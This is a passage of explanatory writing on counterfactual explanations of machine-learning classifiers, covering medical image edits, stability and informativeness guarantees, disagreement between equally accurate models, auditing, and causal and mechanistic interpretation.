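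Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the experts suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex. The classifier also predicted each patient's sex, and the coordinate that thickened the eyeliner raised the predicted probability of "female" as well as that of low haemoglobin. This only partly supports the experts' suspicion, because it shows that two outputs of the same network respond to the same change, but not that one prediction depends on the other. A stronger test would add or remove eyeliner in real photographs. Sex is unlikely to be the only useful information in these photographs. *A deep learning model for novel systemic biomarkers in photographs of the external eye* describes a model that detected low haemoglobin better than a baseline using variables such as age, sex and ethnicity.

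Lang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the direction of the exposure effect in chest X-rays. Their abstract links underexposure to a prediction of "abnormal", but their results describe overexposed, darker images. The experts' explanation fits either direction. Hospital staff often use portable machines for patients too ill to stand, and the exposure of these X-rays varies more, so a classifier could learn to treat exposure as a sign of serious illness. Unlike the researchers' other classifiers, this one had no extra outputs for age or sex, so they could not run even the partial check they made for eyeliner. They suggest training separate classifiers for portable and standard X-rays.

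Another edit could mislead readers into thinking that a pale ring around the cornea is a sign of good health. Adding the ring lowered the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control, even though the ring becomes more common with age and the blood sugar measure used here tends to rise with age. The experts therefore looked at where the photographs came from, which was a diabetes screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere. They suspected that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

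The second finding is that higher collarbones lowered the predicted probability of "Black". The experts had expected the opposite, because collarbones appear higher on X-rays taken in bed and Black patients in the United States are hospitalised more often. In a summary of the work, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report that they compared X-rays taken in bed with the other type and found that the proportions of each race differed in a way that fits the classifier's behaviour. This confirms that the dataset contained a pattern the classifier could have learned, but not that the classifier learned it.

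Lang and colleagues' expert panel included clinicians, engineers and social scientists, who openly discussed why a feature might help the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists worked independently and without knowing the classifier's prediction. Discussion produces more explanations, and Lang and colleagues found that members with different training offered different ones. But people who know the classifier's prediction can more easily see what they expect to see. Sometimes the panel could not describe a change that shifted the prediction.

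Lang and colleagues measured how each coordinate affects the classifier's output on generated images. Experts then interpreted the coordinates as visible features, such as eyeliner or a paler eyelid. The idea that the paler eyelid reflects gland disease caused by diabetes is a hypothesis, and Lang and colleagues say their method wasn't designed to establish causes.

### Separating stain from tissue

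Pathologists stain tissue with dyes, and the colours differ between hospitals. A classifier can learn those colours as a shortcut. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) developed an editing method called MoPaDi and tried to measure how much the colours matter. Their main example was a classifier that predicts from a slide whether a bowel tumour has high microsatellite instability, a genetic condition in which short repeated stretches of DNA accumulate mutations. The classifier was mediocre, with an AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on frozen tissue from another collection, and the researchers treated it mainly as a case for auditing.

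A slide is too large for a network to process whole, so the researchers cut it into tiles and trained the classifier to make one prediction per patient from many tiles. They edited the five most influential tiles of each slide. MoPaDi shifts a tile's features along the classifier's gradient, and a diffusion model generates the edited image. Every tile got the same series of step sizes, even if a smaller step would have flipped the prediction. The classifier uses features from MoPaDi's own encoder, so the edit directly changes the classifier's input. But the existing classifiers that hospitals want to audit usually use other features.

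Three pathologists reviewed 52 series of images, each running from an original tile to its edited version, and marked the features they saw on a checklist. A checklist makes answers easier to compare than free descriptions do, but is less likely to reveal unexpected features. In edits towards high microsatellite instability, glands disappeared, tumour cells formed solid sheets and mucus increased. Earlier research had linked these features to microsatellite instability. In edits in the opposite direction, the glands became more orderly and mucus decreased.

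Žigutytė and colleagues used a separate program, trained by other researchers to recognise cell types, for one of their checks on these observations. It counted more immune cells after edits towards high instability and fewer after edits away from it, which fits what pathologists know about such tumours. The count confirms that the edits changed the number of immune cells in the pictures, but it can't show that this change affected the classifier's score.

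They also trained three other classifiers, each on features from a different large pathology model, and tested them on the edited tiles. The outputs of all three shifted in the intended direction as the edits grew stronger. As with Bender and Morik's second classifier, this agreement can rule out a quirk of one network but not a shared shortcut, because all three learned from the same patients as the original.

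The most informative check concerned stain. Many edits had changed the tissue's colours in ways that resembled differences between hospitals. For each original tile and its edited version, the researchers made two hybrids, one with the original tissue and edited colours, the other with the edited tissue and original colours. They used the scores of all four images to divide the total change in score between stain and tissue. For example, if the original tile scores 0, the tile with only edited colours 1, the tile with only edited tissue 6, and the fully edited tile 9, then the edited colours add 1 to the original tissue and 3 to the edited tissue, an average of 2. The edited tissue adds 6 with the original colours and 8 with the edited colours, an average of 7. The two averages sum to the total change of 9.

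Across 108 patients, edits towards high instability raised the score by a median of 8.9. The median contribution was 7.4 from tissue and 1.1 from stain, and tissue contributed more than stain in every patient. Edits in the other direction lowered the score by 7.6, with 6.6 from tissue and 0.7 from stain. Žigutytė and colleagues call the split approximate because the program that transfers colours may not separate them perfectly from structure. Even so, it shows that tissue structure moves this classifier's score much more than stain does in these edits. "Tissue" here means everything apart from colour, including glands, mucus and immune cells, and the test doesn't show how much each of them contributes.

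A second classifier distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Its predictions can flip before the image has fully changed. At one step size, 98.8% of edited tiles got the opposite prediction, but some tiles edited to look like adenocarcinoma still had features of squamous cell carcinoma that would be unusual in adenocarcinoma. The researchers suggest that the classifier relies more on other features.

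In the comparison of healthy and cancerous bowel tissue, image tiles that the researchers had edited from healthy to cancerous contained slightly more epithelial cells, which line the bowel, than real cancerous tiles. The researchers take this to mean that the classifier had learned to associate these cells with cancer. They acknowledge that the method may be biased towards drawing some cell types, which would produce the same excess whatever the classifier had learned.

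Žigutytė and colleagues describe the edits for microsatellite instability as hypotheses derived from a model. Earlier studies of patients support the links with mucus and immune cells, and the edits add no new evidence for them. If an edit showed a feature that nobody had linked to the condition, researchers would have to look for it in real tumours of known genetic status.

### Edited retinas that pass as real

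Even if doctors recognise the lesions in an edited image, the classifier may not have learned the disease. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, tested whether ophthalmologists recognise the lesions of diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, in such images. A diffusion model, guided by classifiers trained to detect the disease, added its signs to photographs of healthy retinas and removed them from photographs of diseased ones.

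In the first test, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three photographs at a time, for up to 20 seconds, and had to pick out the edited one. They succeeded in 36.3% of trials, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. When the edits came from an older method that used no diffusion model, the ophthalmologists found 90.4% of them. Edits that removed disease were easier to spot than edits that added it, possibly because the diffusion model smoothed the image or left traces of lesions.

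In the second test, five ophthalmologists looked at 20 real and 20 edited photographs and judged whether each showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They were right for 81% of the real images and 78% of the edited ones, where a judgement on an edited image counted as right if it matched the class the edit was meant to produce. The lesions were therefore recognisable as disease. But with so few images, the estimate is imprecise, and the reported interval for accuracy on edited images runs from about 64% to 88%. The researchers had also selected edited photographs that most participants in the first test had taken for real.

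Both tests provide independent evidence about the pictures but much weaker evidence about the classifier. When the ordinary classifier alone guided the diffusion model, the lesions it added to healthy retinas were barely noticeable. To get clear lesions, the researchers added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks. They adjusted its gradient to roughly agree with the ordinary classifier's, then used the result to steer the edit. The visible lesions therefore depend partly on the second classifier and the diffusion model. To find out which lesions the ordinary classifier relies on, an investigator would have to add or remove one kind at a time and record that classifier's score.

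Edits of optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section, were less convincing. Ophthalmologists identified the edited scans more often than chance in every category, including 66.7% of those edited to look healthy. In scans of severe disease, the edits filled cavities with normal-looking tissue but did not restore the normal thickness of the retina, which clinicians use to judge whether a scan is healthy. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model may have been unable to make such a large structural change, or that the classifier may have learned texture and ignored thickness. The images alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but running the classifier on scans in which only the thickness has been changed would test the second.

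Ilanchezian and colleagues propose using such images to train doctors and to motivate patients. A doctor could use a current photograph to show a patient with diabetes how the retina might look after good or poor control of blood glucose. However, the number and size of the lesions in an edit depend on the penalty the researchers chose for departing from the original photograph. When they relaxed it, the lesions became larger, sharper and more numerous. The classifiers had also learned from photographs labelled with a grade of disease, not from records of patients' glucose and retinas over time. It is therefore still a hypothesis that a patient's retina would come to look like either picture.

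## How much one flip reveals about the classifier near a case

A valid counterfactual explanation shows what a classifier predicts for two inputs, the original and the edited one. Readers usually also assume, like the loan applicant who planned to save for two years, that a larger change would work too and that small differences elsewhere won't matter. They may also expect similar people to get the same advice. Günther and colleagues turned these assumptions into three properties that someone with access to the classifier can check.

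### Monotonicity and stability

A counterfactual *x*′ is monotonic in a feature if pushing that feature further in the same direction never loses the desired prediction. In symbols, *f*(*x*′ + *s*·*e*ⱼ) ≥ *t* for every *s* ≥ 0, where *e*ⱼ is one unit of feature *j*. Linear scores always have this property, but decision trees may not. Suppose a tree approves loan applicants with savings of $11,000 to $13,000 and refuses those with $13,000 to $20,000, because a few people in the second band defaulted in the training data. An applicant with $2,000 gets the loan if she saves another $10,000 but not if she saves another $15,000.

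A counterfactual is stable if the desired prediction holds throughout a box around it, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each feature. In the infection program, the shortest edit took the patient to a marker of 1.1 and a temperature of 0.8, right on the decision boundary. A program that stops just past this point reports a valid edit, but a tiny rise in either number brings back the prediction "infection". If the program continued to a marker of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, where the score is −0.5, "no infection" would hold for every marker below 1.05 combined with every temperature below 0.9. Minimising the distance therefore works against stability. When the score is continuous, any edit strictly past the boundary has some such box, so a reader needs to know the box's size.

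Stability around the input requires a box around the original case in which similar people all get the same prediction and the same change flips it for all of them. A second patient with a marker of 1.6 and a temperature of 1.0 has a score of 1.2. The change that is just enough to flip the first patient's prediction lowers the score by about 1, so the second patient still gets the prediction "infection".

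All three properties can fail in classifiers trained on real data. Günther and colleagues show this for a random forest of 20 decision trees trained on census records of income in California.

### What a flip rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked whether a counterfactual tells its reader anything about how the classifier treats other cases. They start with every function the classifier could be, given what the reader already knows. The score for the reader's own case rules out the functions that would give it a different score. The explanation then rules out every function for which the counterfactual would be invalid.

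An explanation that rules out a few functions may still be uninformative, because the remaining functions may allow any behaviour elsewhere. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the flexibility of the sets of possible functions before and after the explanation, using a measure called Rademacher complexity. To compute it, one draws some cases at random, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the function in the set whose scores best match these labels. The complexity is the average quality of the best match over many draws. If a set can match any random labels, knowing that the classifier belongs to it does not help predict the classifier's output on new cases. An explanation is informative if it lowers the complexity.

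Consider a classifier with one feature, scores between −1 and 1, and a threshold of 0. The original case has a feature value of 0 and a score of −0.2, and the edited case has a feature value of 0.5 and a score of 0.3. A third case is drawn at random with a feature value of 0.55, and a coin toss gives it the label −1. If the classifier could be any differentiable function, its score could be 0.3 at 0.5 and fall to −1 by 0.55. The counterfactual would constrain the score of the random case only if the random and edited cases coincided, which has probability zero. The complexity over all differentiable functions therefore stays the same, and the explanation is uninformative, as is any number of such explanations taken together.

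The result changes if the reader knows a limit on how fast the score can change. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if its score changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance. With *L* = 2, the score at 0.55 is at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.2, so no remaining function comes close to the label −1 there. Before the explanation, some functions with the same constant could reach −1 at that point. The counterfactual has reduced the complexity, so it is informative. Günther and colleagues assume that the explanation includes the edited case's score as well as its label. Without the score, the reader could not work out how far the guarantee extends.

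Limiting the size of a decision tree has a similar effect. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, the end points that assign scores. The original case occupies one leaf and the counterfactual must occupy another, which reduces the number of leaves available to match random labels from seven to six.

Günther and colleagues also prove that a minimal edit is informative even over all differentiable functions. If no shorter edit changes the prediction, then every case closer to the original than the edited case gets the original prediction. This determines the prediction across a whole region, and random cases will sometimes fall inside it. But practical searches rarely prove that their edits are minimal. The work has also appeared as *Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions*, which overstates the results for counterfactuals because the minimal edit is an exception.

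### A distance within which nothing flips

A Lipschitz constant also guarantees a distance within which no prediction can change. Let the margin *m* be the gap between a case's score and the threshold. To change the prediction, an edit must move the score by at least *m*. An edit of length *d* moves it by at most *L*·*d*, so *L*·*d* ≥ *m*, or

*d* ≥ *m* / *L*

No edit shorter than *m*/*L* can change the prediction. In the infection program, the weights 2 and 1 give *L* = √5, or about 2.24. The first patient has a margin of 1, so an edit must have a length of at least 1/√5, or about 0.45, to flip the prediction, and the shortest edit has exactly that length. The edited case, with a marker of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, has a margin of 0.5, so the prediction stays "no infection" for every patient within a distance of 0.22 of it.

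For images, the guarantee can be correct but useless. The linear image classifier with 150,528 weights of size 0.001 has *L* = 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.39. With a margin of 0.5, no edit shorter than 1.29 can flip the classification. The shortest edit that does flip it has that length and is too faint to see.

One simple way to bound *L* for a deep network is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. If ten layers can each double it, the product is 1,024, and a margin of 0.5 guarantees only that no flip lies within about 0.0005 of the case. The true *L* may be far smaller, because the layers may not all reach their maximum stretch on the same input. Sampling gradients near the case can underestimate *L* by missing the steepest place, so it provides no guarantee.

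This is also why the theorem about differentiable functions may be too pessimistic for trained networks. A ReLU network with fixed weights has a finite Lipschitz constant, so it can't change as abruptly as the most extreme functions in that set. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know which sets are simple enough for explanations to be useful in practice, and they point to accurate image classifiers whose scores have low curvature. But adversarial examples show that ordinary image classifiers do change their predictions within distances too small to see. Whether the theorem applies also depends on what the reader knows. A developer who has the weights can compute a bound. An applicant who receives only the flip can't rule out abrupt changes, so the large set of functions fairly describes her position even if the bank's network is quite smooth.

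### Equally accurate models that disagree

Researchers can also train several models for the same task and test one model's edits on the others. Models with nearly the same accuracy often classify individual cases differently, which statisticians call predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls the collection of these similarly accurate models the "Rashomon set". If one of them refuses an applicant and another accepts the same applicant, the applicant has some reason to question the refusal.

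Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, used two sets of credit records to compute edits for a linear model or a random forest. They then tested the edits on other models of both kinds whose error rates were within about five percentage points of the original model's. Two of their methods looked for the smallest change, and a third used an autoencoder to keep the edited applicant close to real ones. The autoencoder's edits worked on other models more often than the smallest-change edits in every comparison except the transfer from random forests to linear models on one dataset.

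Small edits transfer badly because they stop just past the boundary, and a slight change to the classifier can move it. Suppose retraining raises the infection program's weight on the marker from 2 to 2.1. An edit to a marker of 1.09 and a temperature of 0.79, just past the old boundary, now scores about 0.08, so the program predicts "infection". The longer edit to 0.9 and 0.7 scores −0.41 and still works.

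In the credit experiments, the more durable edits also required larger changes from applicants, measured by how far each applicant would have to move in the ranking of each feature. One reason was that people who repay their loans rarely have late payments on record. The autoencoder's edits followed this pattern, while one of the minimal methods often left an applicant's late payments unchanged and changed another feature instead.

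In deep networks, a longer edit is not reliably more likely to survive retraining. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, retrained networks with a different random starting point or with one training case removed. In the worst of their tests, the retrained networks gave 94% of the counterfactuals a different prediction from the original network's. In all but one of their comparisons, the length of an edit accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how often this happened. A deep network's boundary bends, so moving away from one part of it can lead towards another, whereas moving further past a linear classifier's single boundary is always safer.

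Black and colleagues found that the network's confidence at the edited case and a low Lipschitz constant around it are better predictors of durability. These are the two quantities in *m*/*L*. Their mathematical argument covers only retraining the last layer with the others frozen, but they also tested full retraining. Their search method, Stable Neighbor Search, looks for edited cases with high confidence and a slowly changing score. *ElliCE* (2026) has the related aim of finding recourse that provably holds across the models in a Rashomon set.

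A counterfactual correctly describes the classifier that produced it, even when other models disagree. But if a classifier differing only in its random starting point would have required a different edit, then neither the credit data nor lending in general requires the original one. The bank's advice may also stop working the next time it retrains its model.

### Models built to mislead the search

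A dishonest model owner can exploit the gap between the shortest edit and the one a search finds. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical auditor who checks a model for discrimination by comparing how large a change two groups need for a better prediction. The owner wants the groups to look equal while secretly letting the favoured group get the better prediction with a much smaller change.

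Slack and colleagues trained such models in two stages. First, they trained a network together with a small, fixed change to the input, so that adding the change to a member of the favoured group gave the desired prediction. Then they adjusted the network so that searches from unaltered cases found equally large edits for both groups, while searches from the altered cases found small ones. They trained the network to predict accurately in both stages. In one example, the search found a smaller edit after a man's age was altered by just half a year.

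This works because the search reduces its objective step by step from its starting point and can stop at a local minimum far from the case. The manipulated network has such a minimum for each unaltered case, and a much nearer one that the search reaches only when it starts from the altered case. Slack and colleagues tested this on data about American communities, with a model that predicts whether violent crime is low. The favoured group was communities without a black majority. The table gives the average size of the edits for four search methods, each with its own manipulated network.

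| Search method | Majority-black communities | Other communities | Other communities, after the secret change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| Sparse version of Wachter's method | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Edits guided by typical cases | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE, which seeks several diverse edits | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

With Wachter's method, the two groups look almost identical, yet the favoured one has edits that are 20 times smaller. The manipulated network was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one, so its accuracy would not reveal the manipulation. The disparity was less well hidden with DiCE, where an auditor could notice the gap of 7 between the groups.

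Slack and colleagues measured the short edits from the original cases, so on average a valid edit of length 1.8 existed when the auditor's search reported one of length 35.3. A method that guaranteed the shortest edit would have exposed the manipulation. Starting the search from a noisy copy of the case reduced the gap from 20-fold to 1.2-fold, but the network in that test was only 75.3% accurate. Smaller networks were also harder to manipulate, but they were less accurate. Letting the search change fewer features weakened the manipulation with little loss of accuracy.

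The experiment assumes that the owner knows which search method the auditor will use. That is realistic if regulators publish their tests, but Slack and colleagues did not establish whether a network trained to fool one method would fool another, or whether any lender has trained one. Their result does show that finding edits of similar average size for different groups with a local search is weak evidence of equal treatment. An auditor could instead pool many people's predictions and explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this approach needs.

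### Stating where the answer holds

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation card, which adds to each counterfactual the region in which it holds. In their credit example, an applicant reads that she needs more savings and will get the loan if she saves enough and does not open a checking account. The card also includes a warning about other features that her actions might change. It ends with a description of the people the same advice applies to, who are in her age group and have a similar financial background.

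A second card, for an income classifier, gives the limits in numbers. The recipient has a bachelor's degree, works 25 hours a week and is predicted to have a low income. Having a master's degree and working 32 hours a week would change the prediction. The new prediction holds for any working week of at least 32 hours and any marital status, but only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's degree. A new occupation could also reverse it. The original prediction and the same advice apply to people aged 33 to 52 with a bachelor's degree who work 25 to 31 hours a week.

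Günther and colleagues get these limits from a decision tree. Each question on the way to a leaf sets a limit on one feature, and together the limits form a box in which the tree always gives the same answer. The box that contains the edited case is therefore a region of stability. To find the people for whom the same change works, they shift this box back by the size of the change and keep the part that overlaps with the original case's leaf. For working hours, "32 or more" shifted back by 7 becomes "25 or more", and the original leaf sets the upper limit at 31.

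The guarantee ends at the edge of the leaf, but the prediction may stay the same beyond it, because the next leaf can have the same prediction. The income card therefore doesn't show whether a doctorate would change the prediction.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative over all continuous functions, whereas monotonicity alone is not enough. Knowing that more savings never hurt, with everything else fixed, settles the prediction only along a single line of cases. When there are several features, a randomly drawn applicant has zero probability of falling on that line, but a box has volume, so some applicants will fall inside it. The card can also show that the region is too small to be useful, which is a reason to disregard the advice. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards prevent misreadings, and a region computed for one model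 gives no information about its replacement.

Unlike a tree, a neural network doesn't let us read off the box directly. *PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) describes an exact method for finding the smallest edit in a ReLU network. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and all inputs with the same on-off pattern share one linear formula. The method lists the patterns that some input can produce, cuts the corresponding regions along the decision boundary, and labels each piece with its prediction. It then finds the nearest piece with the desired label, which gives a provably minimal edit. We could also use the labelled pieces to check a proposed box by confirming that no piece with the wrong label overlaps it.

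The number of patterns is the obstacle. Wachter's small law-school network had two layers of twenty units, which allows 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about a trillion. No input can produce most of them, so Villani and colleagues save time by discarding a partial pattern, and every pattern that extends it, as soon as it proves impossible. This can work for small networks on tabular data, but a large image classifier has far too many units.

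Methods that need less computation are less precise. One uses the distance *m*/*L* around the edited case. Another carries the lowest and highest possible value of every feature through the layers to bound the score over a whole box. These bounds are safe but often loose. For example, if two units always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a calculation that tracks only each unit's range allows anything from −1 to 1. A card based on such loose bounds would guarantee a smaller region than the one where the classification holds.

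Testing random cases inside the box is easier still. If 1,000 of them all get the desired prediction, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of cases in the box do not. That may be enough for a loan applicant with a few features. In an image, the exceptions can involve changes that random noise almost never produces, and a doctor could not interpret a box of permitted brightness values for each pixel. A useful card for a medical image would have to state its limits in terms such as how dark a mole may become, and guarantee the prediction for every image the generator can produce within those limits.

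## Why the same flips can come from different internal computations

Even if we know a classifier's prediction for every possible input, we may still not know how it computes those predictions. Programs with two yes-or-no inputs are the simplest way to show this, because we can test all four input combinations and write out every step.

### Three rules for two signs

Suppose a hospital has three programs that each take as input whether a patient has a fever and whether the patient's inflammation marker is raised. The OR program raises an alarm if at least one sign is present. The AND program raises it only if both are present. The XOR (short for "exclusive or") program orders a repeat test if exactly one sign is present, because the two signs then conflict. The table shows what each program does for a patient with both signs.

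| Program | Output for this patient | Smallest edits that change it | Output with both signs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Alarm | Remove both signs | No alarm |
| AND | Alarm | Remove the fever, or remove the raised marker | No alarm |
| XOR | No repeat test | Remove the fever, or remove the raised marker | No repeat test |

With the OR program, removing either sign alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to trigger the alarm. A doctor who tests one sign at a time will conclude that neither matters. A doctor who sees the minimal edit, which removes both, may conclude that the alarm required both signs, but that is the AND program's rule. The AND program has two equally small edits. If its explanation shows only the removal of the fever, the doctor won't learn that the raised marker was just as necessary. For this patient, the XOR program has the same two minimal edits as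 the AND program, and only removing both signs at once reveals the difference between their rules.

More input edits would close all of these gaps. Four runs are enough to identify each program's rule, but thirty yes-or-no features have over a billion combinations. With continuous features, no finite number of runs is enough unless something limits how abruptly the score can change.

Suppose two programmers write the XOR program differently. The "exclusion" version computes whether at least one sign is present and whether both are, and orders a repeat test if at least one is present but not both. The "two-case" version checks for a fever without a raised marker and for a raised marker without a fever, and orders a repeat test if it finds either. The two versions agree on all four kinds of patient, so they have the same minimal edits everywhere, and testing more inputs cannot distinguish them.

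Their intermediate values differ. For a patient with both signs, the exclusion version's two values are both 1, and the two-case version's are both 0. If an investigator keeps the inputs fixed and forces the exclusion version's "both signs" value to 0, that version orders a repeat test. Forcing either of the two-case version's values to 0 changes nothing, because both are already 0. Removing a step also affects the two versions differently. Without its "both signs" step, the exclusion version follows the OR rule. Without its check for a raised marker alone, the two-case version orders a repeat test only for patients with a fever and a normal marker.

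### Does rerunning a model reveal causes?

Philosophers disagree about how much a counterfactual explains, even at the level of inputs and outputs. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a counterfactual alone identifies some of the causes of a prediction, but call this a shallow explanation because it doesn't show how important each cause is or how the causes interact. They want every counterfactual to come with an equation that remains true when someone intervenes on the features, a requirement they take from James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. They point out that physicists would not accept a list of counterfactual cases in place of the governing equation.

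Writing the hospital programs as equations makes the redundancy and the interaction explicit. If *F* and *M* are 1 when the fever and the raised marker are present and 0 when they are absent, the OR program computes *F* + *M* − *FM*, the AND program computes *FM*, and the XOR program computes *F* + *M* − 2*FM*.

For a neural network, the equation has to be estimated. White and d'Avila Garcez recommend CLEAR, a method that runs the classifier on many artificial cases near the original, fits a regression to the results, and checks it against actual counterfactuals. In their example from census records, changing a person's status to "married" moved a network's output to 0.57, while the fitted equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR can include interaction terms, which it would need here. Without one, a regression fitted to the four XOR cases predicts 0.5 for everyone and shows no effect of either sign.

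The equation they ask for would show which of the three rules a program follows, but not how the program carries out that rule, because both versions of the XOR program have the same equation, *F* + *M* − 2*FM*.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, is more favourable to counterfactuals than a 2022 review by Chou and colleagues, which found it unclear whether they provide causal understanding. Baron uses Woodward's definition of a cause, under which a feature causes a model's output if some intervention on that feature, with the others held fixed, changes the output. Changing an input and rerunning the model is such an intervention.

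By this test, the fever causes the AND program's alarm. Neither sign alone passes for the OR program, but Baron also allows several features to count as a single variable. The two signs then pass together, and each is "part of a cause". Baron concludes that a valid counterfactual always gives genuine causal information, because it always changes some group of features and flips the output.

This guarantee is weak because a group can pass the test even if some of its members have no effect on the prediction. In the earlier X-ray example, changing the hospital's letter and the haze together flips the prediction, so the haze counts as part of a cause even though the score doesn't depend on it. To exclude the haze, the definition would also have to require that no smaller group could flip the prediction.

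Baron also argues that counterfactuals can't be relied on to give complete causal information, because the search for the smallest change leaves out causes that require larger ones. A dishonest bank could choose a distance measure that makes any change of race larger than changes to other features, so race would never appear in its explanations. Race might also matter only in combination with income. Baron therefore proposes giving applicants a searchable list of every cause and part of a cause, which they could use to contest a decision, along with the usual counterfactuals, which suggest what to do next. The number of groups of features to check doubles with each added feature, and Baron leaves open whether anyone could compute the full list.

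Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, objects to describing models in causal terms. A computer that runs a model is a physical system with causes and effects, but the model is a mathematical specification that many computers can execute. Strictly speaking, nothing inside the model causes anything. Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different if the input had been. Rerunning the program is still the easiest way to find such dependence, provided the code has no bugs and the hardware works.

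Most of Woodward's conditions for an intervention carry over to this view, but the direction of explanation has to be justified differently. We want to explain outputs by inputs, yet a mathematical relation can be read in either direction, and a counterfactual search starts from a desired output and finds an input. Buijsman bases the direction on the order of execution. A program needs the input before it can compute the output, and overwriting the output doesn't change the input.

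The choice between "cause" and "dependence" matters little to a doctor reading about a fever. The kind of mathematical object the model is matters more. If the model were only the function from inputs to outputs, the two versions of the XOR program would be the same model, and there would be no further fact about how it reached its answer. Buijsman keeps the two versions distinct by treating software as a set of instructions and allowing the output to depend on internal parameters as well as inputs.

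### Features that were enough for the prediction

A minimal edit tells the doctor what would have to change, but not which features were already enough for the prediction. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply a definition that Halpern published in 2016 and that covers both. A set of pixels explains a label if it meets three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** whenever these pixels have their present values, the classifier gives this label, whatever the rest of the image contains.
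- **Necessity:** at least one of the pixels belongs to a smallest possible group whose change would alter the label. The group may include pixels outside the set.
- **Minimality:** no smaller part of the set meets the other two requirements.

Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election in which a candidate needs only one vote and three people can vote or abstain. If two of them vote for the candidate, each vote explains the victory by itself, although the result changes only if both abstain. An earlier adaptation of the definition, by Mothilal and colleagues, required an explanation to contain the whole group of votes that changes the outcome. This made all three votes together the only acceptable explanation, which Chockler and Halpern consider unreasonable.

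Suppose a patient has both a fever and a raised marker, and two programs each raise an alarm. The OR program raises an alarm for either sign alone, so the minimal edit that turns it off removes both. The AND program raises an alarm only when both signs are present, so a minimal edit removes just one. A doctor who sees only the edit could therefore mistake the OR program's two separate reasons for a single combined one, or half of the AND program's combined reason for the whole.

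Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a classifier might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. The label stays "cat" as long as any one of these sets is intact, so an edit that changes the label has to alter something in each set. When a counterfactual image changes many parts of an animal, the classifier may therefore need all of those parts or only a few.

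Chockler and Halpern prove that the necessity requirement follows from the other two if no pixel influences another, every combination of pixel values is possible, and some image gets a different label. In practice, a set of pixels is rarely sufficient in every image, so they also define partial explanations, which need to hold only with a stated probability. Their proof does not obviously extend to partial explanations.

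When a classifier reports "no tumour" on a brain scan, almost any single pixel would seem sufficient to explain the answer, because tumours are so rare in the general population. Chockler and Halpern propose requiring near certainty and calculating the probabilities from scans of patients with suspected tumours. A satisfactory explanation would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. They write that no existing tool for explaining image classifiers can produce such explanations.

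Sufficient sets add information that a single minimal edit leaves out. But they too depend only on inputs and outputs, so the two versions of the XOR program have the same sufficient sets for every patient.

### Changing values inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability aims to distinguish such programs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A standard technique, activation patching, runs a network on two inputs, copies a hidden value from one run into the other, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The "clean" input produces the behaviour of interest, and the "corrupted" input does not. Copying a corrupted value into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour, while copying a clean value into the corrupted run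 ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient.

The difficulties with OR and AND also arise inside the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a unit that is active only if two earlier units both are. Noising either earlier unit changes the output, so noising identifies both. Denoising either one has no effect, because the other is still corrupted. If the unit needs only one of the two, the results are reversed, and noising either one alone has no effect.

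Searching one unit at a time can also miss inputs that matter. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how this happens in a denoising search on an AND unit. When the search restores the first input, the output doesn't change, so the search discards that input as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring the second input then changes the output, so the search reports only the second. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) found the corresponding failure for OR. In a toy network built to compute 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), which is 1 whenever *x* or *y* is 1, none of the paper's three search methods identified both inputs.

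Patching in both directions, and patching several units together, can reveal these structures. The hospital programs were also easier to study because we knew what each intermediate value meant. In a trained network, an investigator has to work out those meanings too.

### Many explanations that fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests would identify a single explanation of a network's computation. They trained a network to compute XOR using two hidden layers of three units each, so that it was small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. An explanation had to specify an algorithm made of logic gates and the part of the network that carries it out.

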